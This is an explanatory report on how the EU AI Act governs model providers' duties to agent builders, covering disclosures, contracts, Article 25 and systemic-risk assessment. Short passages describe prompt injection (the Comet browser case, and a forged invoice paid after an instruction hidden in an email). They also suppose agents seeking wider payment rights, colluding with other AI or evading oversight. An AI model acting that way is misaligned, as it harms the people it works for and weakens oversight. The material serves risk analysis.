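The companies did best, averaging 75%, on the group of indicators that matters most to builders, which Wan and colleagues call downstream mitigations. It covers, among other things, whether a developer gives builders built-in or recommended defences against attacks and publishes guidance on responsible use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earned all five points, Mistral four, xAI two and DeepSeek none.

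So the invoice firm will usually find advice on how to protect its agent, but it will have more trouble finding out whether the protection works. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well the safeguards trained into their models worked, and no company released enough for outsiders to repeat such a test. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

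A company can also earn a point in this Index for disclosing very little. Nine companies earned one for disclosing which agent protocols they support, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. Alibaba published worked examples for builders, but some of the others got the same point for only naming the protocols.

All 13 companies publish a change log, but six of them, including Amazon, Mistral and xAI, had no public rules on how they version and retire models. Amazon was more open in 2024, when it promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate, which would help a builder whose agent depends on one version. For the newer Nova models, it stated that it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol, although its cloud service assigns each model a lifecycle stage.

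Companies that have signed at least one chapter of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that have signed none. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since the gap shrinks to about four points without IBM. The Code also came out while Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write it, were already scoring, so they do not credit it with any effect on the scores.

### Mistral's documents set against Annex XII

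Mistral is the only EU company in that sample and the lowest scorer among the Code's full signatories. But *Mistral Large 3.0*, a more recent page on its legal site, offers the model's documentation as a zip file. The page lists a base version and an instruct version (trained to follow instructions), both released on 2 December 2025 and each classified as a "General Purpose AI Model". Both are active, with no retirement date.

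Mistral has evidently organised the page around the Act's vocabulary. The zip file is labelled "Last documentation", which doesn't make clear whether it contains a completed Model Documentation Form. Mistral doesn't have to publish one, because the Code only encourages signatories to consider making their documentation public.

The model card for another model, Mistral Medium 3.5, has more of the practical detail. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes to such documents, lists a context length of 256,000 tokens, the two API addresses through which the model supports function calling, and prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

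The invoice firm can use these figures to check whether its invoices fit in the context window and to estimate what they cost to process. Its worst case from the earlier example, an invoice with four supplier catalogues, came to about 226,000 tokens and would fit. An ordinary invoice takes twenty calls, and the agent resends the whole growing text with each one, so the calls add up to about 690,000 input tokens, which cost roughly a dollar before any discount. Annex XII doesn't require providers to disclose prices, but they have to publish or quote them to sell access to a model.

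The table compares Mistral's pages with what Wan and colleagues found for older models, the 2025 flagships Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Mistral Medium 3.

| Annex XII item | Mistral's newer pages | The four 2025 flagship models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended tasks | Agents and coding (Medium 3.5) | No matching indicator |
| Usage policy | Not on these pages | All four companies publish one |
| Release date | 2 December 2025 (Large 3.0) | No matching indicator |
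| Interaction with outside software | Function calling through two API addresses (Medium 3.5) | Anthropic, Google and Mistral disclose agent protocols; OpenAI does not |
| Architecture and parameters | Open weights, which a builder can inspect (Medium 3.5) | Anthropic earned one of four points for model information, the others none |
| Licence | Modified MIT licence (Medium 3.5) | All four companies publish terms of use |
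| Maximum input | 256,000 tokens (Medium 3.5) | No matching indicator |
| Training data | Public summary (Ministral 3) | No points for data properties |

The Index has no indicator for the format of outputs or the versions of related software, although a control loop depends on both.

Mistral may have no duty under Annex XII to provide information to builders who use Medium 3.5. If the changes in its "modified" MIT licence don't rule out the open-source exemption, and the model carries no systemic risk, Mistral publishes the model card voluntarily. The card describes the model as "optimized for agentic and coding use cases", so a builder might reasonably expect Mistral to know how the model performs with tools.

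Builders can look for changes in several places. According to the directory page *Mistral AI models*, Mistral's overview of its models includes a table of deprecated and retired ones. ConductAtlas sells same-day alerts when a company changes its documents, and notes that Mistral has changed this card before. The invoice firm would learn from such an alert that the text has changed, but not whether the model now handles suppliers' emails differently.

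### What the law adds

Annex XII adds little to what providers already publish about connecting a model to tools. A provider that charges by the token loses money if builders cannot work out how to send a request, so it has good reason to explain function calling well, and probably at greater length than the Form asks for.

The legal duty is more useful as a minimum, because providers can drop voluntary disclosures with their next model. Mistral's score fell from 55 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and Meta's from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped publishing its training compute. A provider covered by Annex XII cannot withdraw the listed items from builders. But the list does not include notice and time to migrate, which Amazon promises and which agent builders would miss more than most of these disclosures.

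The law has probably had its largest effect on what providers publish about training data. In 2025, Mistral earned none of the 34 points for the resources behind its model. Since then, Mistral AI (2026) has published a summary of the training content of Ministral 3, a different model family from the one scored, as Article 53 requires. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, drawn from public datasets, user data, synthetic data and data curated by outside suppliers. It also names the earlier model from which Ministral 3 derives. This is progress in transparency, but it gives the invoice firm little help because the summary is too broad to show whether the training data included records of tool use.

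The duty therefore seems mainly to cover information that agent builders can already get. The firm can find the context length and the request format without any legal right to them, but Annex XII does not list information the firm cannot find, such as the rate of wrong function calls.

### What providers may share privately

All of this concerns public pages, but a provider can also send builders their part of the Form through a customer portal or in a file under a confidentiality agreement. A large customer may receive test results that nobody else sees. Neither Index could detect these private disclosures, and both closed before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching the model duties.

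Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that companies hold back information they are willing to share. Reports written by the companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. For 59% of the indicators on resources such as data and compute, only company-written reports earned a point. For indicators on downstream use, the share was 22%, so asking companies may reveal less new information on the subjects builders care about. Part of the difference in scores is because more open companies were readier to cooperate. Even on six indicators that anyone could check publicly, the cooperating companies averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

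A builder should still ask, because the standard public documents give the least information about a weakness that attackers already exploit. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet, the AI browser of the search company Perplexity, could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. They warn that documentation of the model alone can falsely reassure buyers, since what an agent does also depends on its tools and its autonomy. A model provider cannot test every agent, but it can measure how often its model follows hidden instructions in a standard set-up with a browser and an email account, and the invoice firm should request that figure first.

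## What do usage policies and API terms settle between provider and agent builder?

Usage policies and API terms settle what an agent builder may do with a model, when the model's developer may cut off access, and who pays when the agent causes a loss. They cannot release either company from its duties under the AI Act. If the agent is high-risk, the Act requires a written agreement between the builder and its suppliers, including the model's supplier. The separate duty in Article 25(2) to help a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one does not bind a developer that supplies only a model.

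### Where the Act refers to these documents

A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a model. Annex XII entitles builders to see it. Annex XI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, also requires it in the file for authorities.

Each model provider decides what its usage policy forbids. The Act does not define "usage policy" or prescribe its content. It only ensures that agent builders and authorities can find out what is forbidden.

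A usage policy binds only those who have accepted it. The invoice firm accepts the developer's policy when it signs up for the API, but the firm's customers have no contract with the developer. If the policy requires a person to approve large payments, the firm has to repeat that rule in its own terms or build it into the agent's permissions. Otherwise a customer who has broken no agreement could put the firm in breach of its contract with the developer.

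For high-risk agents, Article 25(4) goes beyond disclosure and requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page (July 2026 wording). The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

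The Digital Omnibus added the words "AI model", which removed any doubt that a company supplying only a model has to make such an agreement. Shortly before the Omnibus became law, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, still had to treat models as a kind of component.

The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, free of charge. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as something the AI Office could develop. The sentence on these terms covers suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", and the Omnibus did not add AI models to it. The AI Office would probably count an AI model as a component, because terms that left out the model would be of little use to most agent builders.

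### What the clauses can settle

Article 25(4) does not apply to the invoice firm, because its agent is not high-risk. The firm therefore depends on the API terms and the usage policy for everything that Article 53 does not give it. These clauses matter most for an agent:

| Clause | What the two companies can settle | What they cannot change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic use | Whether the model may work unsupervised, and with which tools | The builder's role as provider of the agent |
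| Human confirmation | Which actions need a person's approval | Whether the agent is high-risk |
| Banned uses | Which uses breach the contract | The bans in Article 5, even if the contract allows the use |
| Monitoring | Which requests the developer may inspect, and why | Data protection law, and the logs that a high-risk system must keep |
| Suspension | When the developer may cut off access, and with how much notice | The builder's duties for agents it has already sold |
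| Indemnity | Which company reimburses the other after a claim | Which company an authority may fine |
| Responsibility for actions | Whether the builder answers to the developer for every function call | The rights of outsiders, such as a supplier still waiting for its money |

The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems to mean that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change the system's intended purpose or area of use. On this reading, if a developer used a confirmation clause to require a recruiter to approve every rejection that a hiring agent proposed, this might prevent some bad decisions, but the agent would still be high-risk.

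The clauses on responsibility and indemnity determine who bears a loss. Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged invoice for 40,000 euros because the model followed an instruction hidden in an email. The customer demands the money from the firm, which had promised that the agent would match every invoice to an order. The firm then tries to recover the money from the developer. If the API terms make the firm responsible for every function call it carries out, it may recover nothing. If they cap the developer's liability at the past year's fees, and the firm paid 6,000 euros in that time, it recovers at most 6,000 of the 40,000 euros.

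Articles 53 and 55 do not change this result, because they contain no rules on compensation between companies. The firm's cheapest protection is its own payment limit. If every payment above 500 euros needs a clerk's approval, the clerk sees the forged invoice before the money leaves, regardless of the API terms.

A contract can also give a builder things that Annex XII leaves out, such as the rate of wrong function calls, test results on hidden instructions, or three months' notice before the developer retires a version. A small firm can rarely negotiate a large developer's standard terms, but it can compare the terms of several developers before choosing one.

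Some builders access a model through a cloud company that hosts models from several developers. Schnurr points out that such a builder has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the developer. The builder then has to check whether the cloud company's terms include the developer's usage policy, and whether the cloud company has promised to pass on news about the model.

With an open-weight model, the licence replaces the API terms. When the model runs on the agent builder's own servers, the developer cannot inspect requests or cut off access, so it can enforce a ban only by invoking the licence, if necessary in court. In turn, the builder usually has nobody to hold responsible when the model fails. The developer also has a reason to ban few uses, because too many restrictions can disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

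### Why a contract cannot remove a statutory duty

A contract binds the companies that agree to it. The AI Act's duties also protect people outside the contract, and public authorities enforce them. If the API terms state that customers waive all rights to information about the model, the invoice firm might have trouble suing the developer for breach of contract. The developer would still owe the information under Article 53, and the Commission could fine the developer for withholding it. The companies can agree that one will reimburse the other for a fine, but whether a court would enforce that promise depends on national law.

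Schnurr reaches the same conclusion for Article 25(4). Because the provision is mandatory, the parties cannot waive it once the supplier falls within its scope. They can still decide how and how much the supplier helps, as long as the builder can comply.

Another part of Article 25 supports this. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of that system, but Article 25(1)(a) makes this "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. For example, a recruitment agency could sell a software company's hiring agent under its own brand and agree that the software company keeps the provider's obligations. Article 25 does not include this wording for a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The legislature evidently chose to let contracts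 move these duties only for rebranding. Even then, it is unclear whether an authority must accept the allocation or whether the agency only gets a claim against the software company.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also attaches a penalty to breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) by adding them to the list in Article 99(4), which did not mention Article 25 before. Fines under that paragraph go up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the 2024 wording of *Article 99*. The new entry covers "providers and operators". A model developer is a provider under the Act, but a company that only supplies an agent with a search service may be neither a provider nor an operator. It would then have a duty under Article 25(4) but face no fine under this entry.

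These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for a hiring agent. A builder that signs a three-year contract today for a high-risk agent should include the assistance it will need then.

### What a written agreement has to contain for a high-risk agent

Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) gives recruitment as an example of a high-risk use under Annex III. The builder of an agent that screens job applicants therefore needs a written agreement with the developer of its model. Article 25(4) does not list what belongs in it. Schnurr goes through the requirements for high-risk systems and proposes what suppliers might have to share for each. For the hiring agent, his main proposals would mean:

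- **Risk management:** the model's intended purpose, the risks the developer has found, what it has done about them, and what it has tested.
- **Data:** the type and quality of the training data, known gaps, and the results of any checks for bias.
- **Accuracy and security:** the model's average performance, how far it varies between settings, what makes it worse, and known weaknesses.
- **Monitoring after release:** updates, newly discovered risks, and serious incidents in other systems that use the same model.
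- **Logs:** whether the developer keeps records of the agent's requests, and when the builder may see them.

The invoice firm has no clear right to much of this information. The builder of the hiring agent can ask for error rates and bias checks under Article 25(4), because it must show that its system is accurate and that it has dealt with bias. A high-risk provider must also keep the logs that are under its control, but a builder that uses a model through an API typically cannot see the logs on the developer's servers.

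Schnurr's categories are proposals for discussion and have no legal force. He also argues that a supplier should have to answer a request only if the builder needs the information for a specific obligation under the Act, and that the builder should be able to ask more about inputs that do more to shape the system's risks. So the hiring agent's builder could ask a great deal about the model that ranks the applicants and very little about the program that converts their CVs to plain text. This seems sensible, since a developer with thousands of customers could not answer every speculative question.

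He suggests that a developer could publish the model's purpose and main functions, and share performance figures with individual builders under a confidentiality agreement. It could show its most sensitive material to an independent third party, which would check it and report the outcome to the builder. Sending the material to an authority instead would go further than the current text, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the builder. The agreement should also oblige the developer to announce changes without a request, since a builder cannot ask about an update it does not know about.

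Article 25(5) protects trade secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, even though paragraph 4 contains a duty to share information and paragraph 3 does not. This looks like a numbering error. Schnurr relies instead on Recital 88, under which a supplier's duty to share should not compromise its intellectual property or trade secrets.

Article 25(4) is harder to apply to open-weight models. It exempts suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models. The publisher of an open-source control loop therefore doesn't need a written agreement with the hiring agent's builder, but the developer of an open-weight model does. Article 53, by contrast, exempts the developer of an ordinary open-source model from informing builders. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires an agreement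 with every builder who downloads the model for a high-risk system, even though the developer may not know that builder exists.

Schnurr would avoid this result by applying Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system. An anonymous download under a public licence would hardly count. His reading is practical, but the text has no such condition, and it would leave the builder to find out everything about an open-weight model by testing it. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series his paper belongs to. Large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading, though CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the paper's content.)

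### When an exclusion in the terms is not enough

A company that sells a general agent platform may not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) of the Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Paragraph 12 of the draft also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If all these materials present a system as useful for almost anything, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the high-risk uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding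 a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions.

Paragraph 12 uses the foreseeability of a use as a sign that the provider intended it, which is open to a reasonable objection. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the draft confirms two paragraphs earlier that misuse falls outside the intended purpose. If a provider forbids hiring in its terms and a customer uses the system for hiring anyway, that looks like foreseeable misuse. The objection is strong for a company that advertises help with "any office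 task" and never mentions hiring, but weak for one whose website shows the agent sorting CVs, because that company has told customers what the product is for.

Paragraph 12 covers only AI systems, so a developer that sells access to a bare model cannot become the provider of a high-risk system just because its usage policy is vague. But the same developer's own agent or chat product is a system, so its sales materials and usage policy have to agree on what customers may do with it.

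The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 and held a consultation until 23 July. In early September they were still listed as a draft on their web page. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Like the draft, the final version will not be binding, but it will influence the national authorities that check how companies classify their systems, so a company that relies on a single sentence in its terms is taking a risk.

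### What the first provider owes under Article 25(2)

Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that another company first put on the market if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Under Article 25(2), the original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider.

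Since the Omnibus, this cooperation expressly includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

The duty to disclose failure modes is particularly useful for agents. A platform company that knows its agent sometimes loses its instructions during long tasks must tell the new provider, but it is debatable whether a model provider must tell builders about such a weakness.

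The documentation must be sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations in Article 16. This requirement may be difficult to apply if the original system was not high-risk, because its provider never had to write the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The new provider could argue that the requirement obliges the original provider to write it now. The original provider could answer that it can only hand over documents that exist. The Omnibus recitals do not explain the change, but the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify the point.

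None of this applies if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A platform company can therefore avoid the duty with a clear statement. Because Article 25(2) and the draft guidelines ask different questions, the same exclusion can have different effects:

| How the platform company presents its product | What follows when a recruitment agency uses it to screen applicants |
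| --- | --- |
| Only as a customer support agent, with no mention of hiring | The agency becomes the provider, and the platform company must help it |
| As an office agent, with hiring clearly excluded in all materials | The agency becomes the provider, and the platform company owes no help under Article 25(2) |
| As an agent for any office task, with a template for sorting CVs and an exclusion only in the terms of service | Under the draft guidelines, the system was high-risk from the start, and the platform company has the provider's duties itself |

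The platform company is therefore worst off if its terms forbid use in hiring but it promotes that use anyway, because it could then take on the full set of high-risk duties. If it had said nothing about hiring and sold a narrow product, it would have to give the agency some documents and access.

### Does Article 25(2) bind a company that supplies only a model?

Suppose the platform in the second row runs on a model that another company supplies through an API. The recruitment agency writes new instructions, connects the platform to its applicant database and uses the agent to rank candidates. This changes the system's purpose, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, though it may see itself as an ordinary customer. It needs information about the model, but the platform company has excluded hiring as a permitted use and won't help.

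The agency cannot rely on Article 25(2) against the model developer. The duty falls on "the provider that initially placed the AI system on the market", and the developer supplied a model, which became a system only when the platform company added its components. The Omnibus supports this reading because it added "AI model" next to "AI system" in the list of supplies in Article 25(4) but did not mention models in Article 25(2). The addition would have been unnecessary if "AI system" already covered models.

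The result could be different if the developer had supplied the model with its own search, code execution and loop. As an earlier section explained, such a package arguably counts as a system, and the developer would then have to cooperate with its own customer if that customer turned the package into a high-risk system. In the agency's case, however, the product that changed purpose was the platform company's, so the platform company would probably still be the original provider.

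Article 25(4) looks more promising for the agency. The developer supplies an AI model that is now part of what has become a high-risk system. On its face, the provision entitles the agency to a written agreement with the developer, although the two have never dealt with each other. Schnurr accepts that the wording points to direct agreements between the high-risk provider and each supplier, but he prefers a chain in which the agency deals only with the platform company, which gets what it needs from the developer. A provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, and a platform may use several models from different developers.

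The chain is easier to operate, but in this example it fails at the first step. The platform company has excluded hiring, and Schnurr thinks a supplier should be able to avoid Article 25(4) by clearly ruling out high-risk use, unless its conduct or the circumstances show that it knew of and accepted that use. Article 25(4) has no such exception, but he is probably right about the platform company, because the exception in Article 25(2) would achieve little if the same company owed much the same help under paragraph 4.

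The argument is less convincing for the model developer. Its usage policy may not mention hiring, and the platform company's exclusion concerns the platform, not the model. The agency could ask the developer for an agreement, but if the developer refuses because it has no contract with the agency, neither the Act nor any final guidance clearly settles who is right. The agency can also argue that it is now a downstream provider, since it provides a system that contains the model, and request the information in Annex XII. The developer might reply that the agency took over a system that already contained the model and never integrated the model itself.

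If the developer's usage policy does forbid use in hiring, the agency could lose its agent without having broken any agreement with the developer. The platform company probably had to accept that policy, so the agency's use may put the platform company in breach of contract, and the developer may suspend the platform company's access.

Some suppliers are search engines and websites that the agent selects while it runs, for example to look up applicants' former employers. Their operators may not know they are contributing to a hiring decision, and Schnurr considers written agreements with them infeasible. He suggests limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract, which would leave the agency responsible for checking what its agent reads.

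The agency can avoid most of these problems by choosing a different product. A platform company that accepts hiring as a use can promise in one contract to get the model's error rates, bias tests and incident reports from the developer and pass them on. The agency should ask for proof that the developer has agreed to this, because the platform company cannot pass on information it has no right to receive.

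## How do autonomy and tool use count as risk factors?

Autonomy and tool use can change a model provider's duties in two ways. The Commission may consider them when deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, and a provider whose model is already in that class must consider them when assessing what harm it could do. Neither rule requires a provider to reduce a model's autonomy for its own sake. The effect on classification seems to be only theoretical so far, because training compute has determined which models are classified as carrying systemic risk.

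### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can be classed as having systemic risk. Either it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to meet the first condition. The legal test for that condition is what the model can do, although the Commission's FAQ calls it the "compute threshold condition".

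According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after learning that it will. A developer that has planned a training run above 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. With the notification, it may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

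Weak agent abilities alone would probably not be enough to show that a model poses no systemic risk. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but cannot produce a usable function call. The text it writes could still help someone design a weapon, and a builder could write a loop that turns its ordinary sentences into tool requests.

Autonomy and tool use count as risk factors when the Commission decides whether to designate a model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Commission makes an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. In its FAQ entry on agents, the Commission places autonomy and tool use under point (e) of the annex and thinks they can be decisive. This can be consistent with an overall assessment,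 because strong tool use could decide a close case but would hardly be enough to qualify an otherwise ordinary model.

Tool access is a difficult criterion to apply to a model, because a model has no tools until somebody connects them. If the European Commission counted only the tools that the provider hosts, a provider could escape the criterion by leaving all tools to its customers. If it counted every tool that a builder might connect, every model that supports function calling would have access to almost everything, and the criterion would not distinguish between them. How well the model uses tools is a better guide. An older Commission Q&A lists capability evaluations alongside tool access, so the Commission can consider both.

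### No known designation

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not designated any model as posing systemic risk, whether for its autonomy, its tools or any other reason. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but no official list appears to have been published.

One likely reason is the Commission's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that, according to an internal document, the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its agenda for the year. This delays any further detail on the criteria, but the Commission can still designate models because Annex XIII applies without further rules.

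Another reason is that the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, is new. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to designation. The Commission has appointed 60 members, whose remit includes classifying models, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). In July, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reported that the panel had held its first meeting.

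### A smaller model with strong agent abilities

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 10^24 for reinforcement learning on long computer tasks. The total, 3 × 10^24, is less than a third of the threshold. The model can operate software for hours as well as the best models on the market, but it is mediocre at science and languages.

A developer may have systemic-risk duties even when the compute presumption does not apply, because Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute. The Act does not specify whether such a model must match the most advanced models in every area or only in one.

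The developer would argue that a model must be strong across the whole range of capabilities, because the class is meant for the most advanced models and would include many specialised ones if a single strong skill were enough. The opposing argument is that a model that can break into computer networks unaided is no safer because it does other tasks poorly. The second argument seems stronger where the skill itself could cause large-scale harm, but the developer has a respectable case for not notifying the Commission. The Commission would then have to find out about the model some other way and designate it. Designation fits such a model well, since it covers equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities.

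The developer would benefit from an official figure to compare its results with. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical change makes this necessary, but the July 2026 text of the article still contains only one figure, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter worried that the compute threshold would cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would have the chapter's duties, but that estimates pointed to hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They recommended updating the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds that take capabilities into account.

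A capability threshold could deal with both mistakes, but it has a practical drawback. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but learns how good the model is as an agent only afterwards, and test results depend on the scaffolding used. If an elaborate loop makes a middling model perform like a leading one, much of that ability comes from the system around the model, and the developer could fairly object to a designation based on another company's work.

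Designation would also affect agent builders, because the developer of a designated open-weight model would lose the open-source exemption and have to start giving them the Annex XII information. The developer could ask the Commission to reassess the model after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. A developer that hosts its model might withdraw a risky tool and offer that as a reason, but one that has published the weights cannot take back copies that builders have already downloaded.

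### How a provider identifies systemic risks

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. For signatories, Commitment 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how to identify them. The provider then measures the abilities behind a risk in its model evaluations.

The provider first lists risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, and threats to economic security and democratic processes. The provider must also take account of what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, which the glossary defines as situations that could have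 become serious incidents but did not. For example, a provider that knows a competitor's agent almost caused a serious accident must take that near miss into account.

Next it analyses the nature of each listed risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk: a specific link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the potential to spread at scale across the value chain.

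Six further characteristics count towards a finding of systemic risk but are not required. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors to cause disproportionate harm. Several of these apply to agents. An agent that acts without waiting for a person can do damage faster than people can respond, and a payment or a deleted database is harder to undo than an error in generated text.

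The provider also analyses the sources of each risk, meaning the factors that could give rise to it. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 of them. The provider uses the nature and sources of each risk to decide which risks on its list are systemic. It then adds the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, which every signatory has to assess.

Finally, under Measure 2.2, the provider writes scenarios for each identified risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as illustrations of how a risk could occur in real-world conditions. The measure is a single sentence and requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be "appropriate".

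In a scenario for an agent, a criminal might download an open-source control loop, connect a model to it, and give the model a code editor, an internet connection and a list of hospitals. The loop keeps the model working for several days. The model finds a flaw in a common remote-access program, writes software that exploits it, and tries it on every hospital on the list. The scenario has to mention the loop and the tools, because the model could not reach a hospital without them. The provider therefore has to describe particular scaffolding, beyond being aware of scaffolding in general.

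Under recital (g) of the chapter, signatories also recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates and development trends when they identify risks. If builders are giving agents longer tasks and wider permissions every few months, scenarios based only on last year's products would not reflect that trend.

### The agent-related sources

Appendix 1.3 sorts most risk sources into capabilities (what the model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its configuration and setting let it do). The table shows how the entries most relevant to agents apply to the invoice agent.

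| Group | Source in Appendix 1.3 | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Operating autonomously | The model handles an invoice in twenty calls without help |
| Capability | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | It spreads a month of payments so that the account never runs dry |
| Capability | Using tools, including computer use | It requests payments correctly and clicks through a supplier's website |
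| Propensity | "Power-seeking" or harmful resistance to new goals | It asks for wider payment rights than its task needs |
| Propensity | "Colluding" with other AI | It and a supplier's agent settle on a price that hurts the buyer |
| Propensity | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | It and a second agent each pay the same invoice |
| Affordance | Access to tools | The firm connects it to a payment service |
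| Affordance | Level of human oversight | A clerk sees only payments above 500 euros |
| Affordance | Interactions with other AI | It reads emails that other companies' agents have written |

The appendix lists both autonomy and tool use under capabilities and again under affordances. The ability to work unaided is a capability, but the "degree of model autonomy" is also given as an example of the level of human oversight, which is an affordance. Skill with tools is a capability, and access to them is an affordance. Separating skill from access makes sense, because a model that is excellent at operating a bank's website can't move money without a login, and a poor one with a login can do a lot of damage.

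The division also affects what the model provider knows. The provider trains the model and can study its capabilities and propensities, but it has to make assumptions about most of the affordances, including the clerk, because the invoice firm decides those and need not report its decisions. Assuming that a clerk is always there would be unwise, since any builder can remove the clerk by changing a setting. End users of systems that contain the model also count under the appendix, and a provider that sells through an API can usually only estimate how many there are.

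Other entries that matter for agents include the ability to evade human oversight, the ability to control physical systems, a lack of reliability, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests. The European Commission cites autonomy, planning, tool access, oversight and interaction with other AI as parts of the chapter that concern agents, but it cites none of the propensities. These are only examples, and the list of sources is itself non-exhaustive, so the omission does not show that propensities are irrelevant to agents.

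### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 contains four risks that a signatory must assess even if its own process would not have turned them up.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is that a model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon. The model's knowledge probably matters most, but agent abilities add to the risk when the model can also order materials or run laboratory software.

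Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing of exploits, operational use and scaling of attacks. These are agentic tasks, and general agentic skill carries over to them. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), a legal commentary, uses the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as its most capable system for coding and agentic tasks. The commentary attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to these broader abilities, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners, partly to limit misuse.

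Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An agent can hold thousands of long conversations at once and adapt each to its reader, which fits the definition's emphasis on multi-turn interactions and on people who cannot tell they are being influenced.

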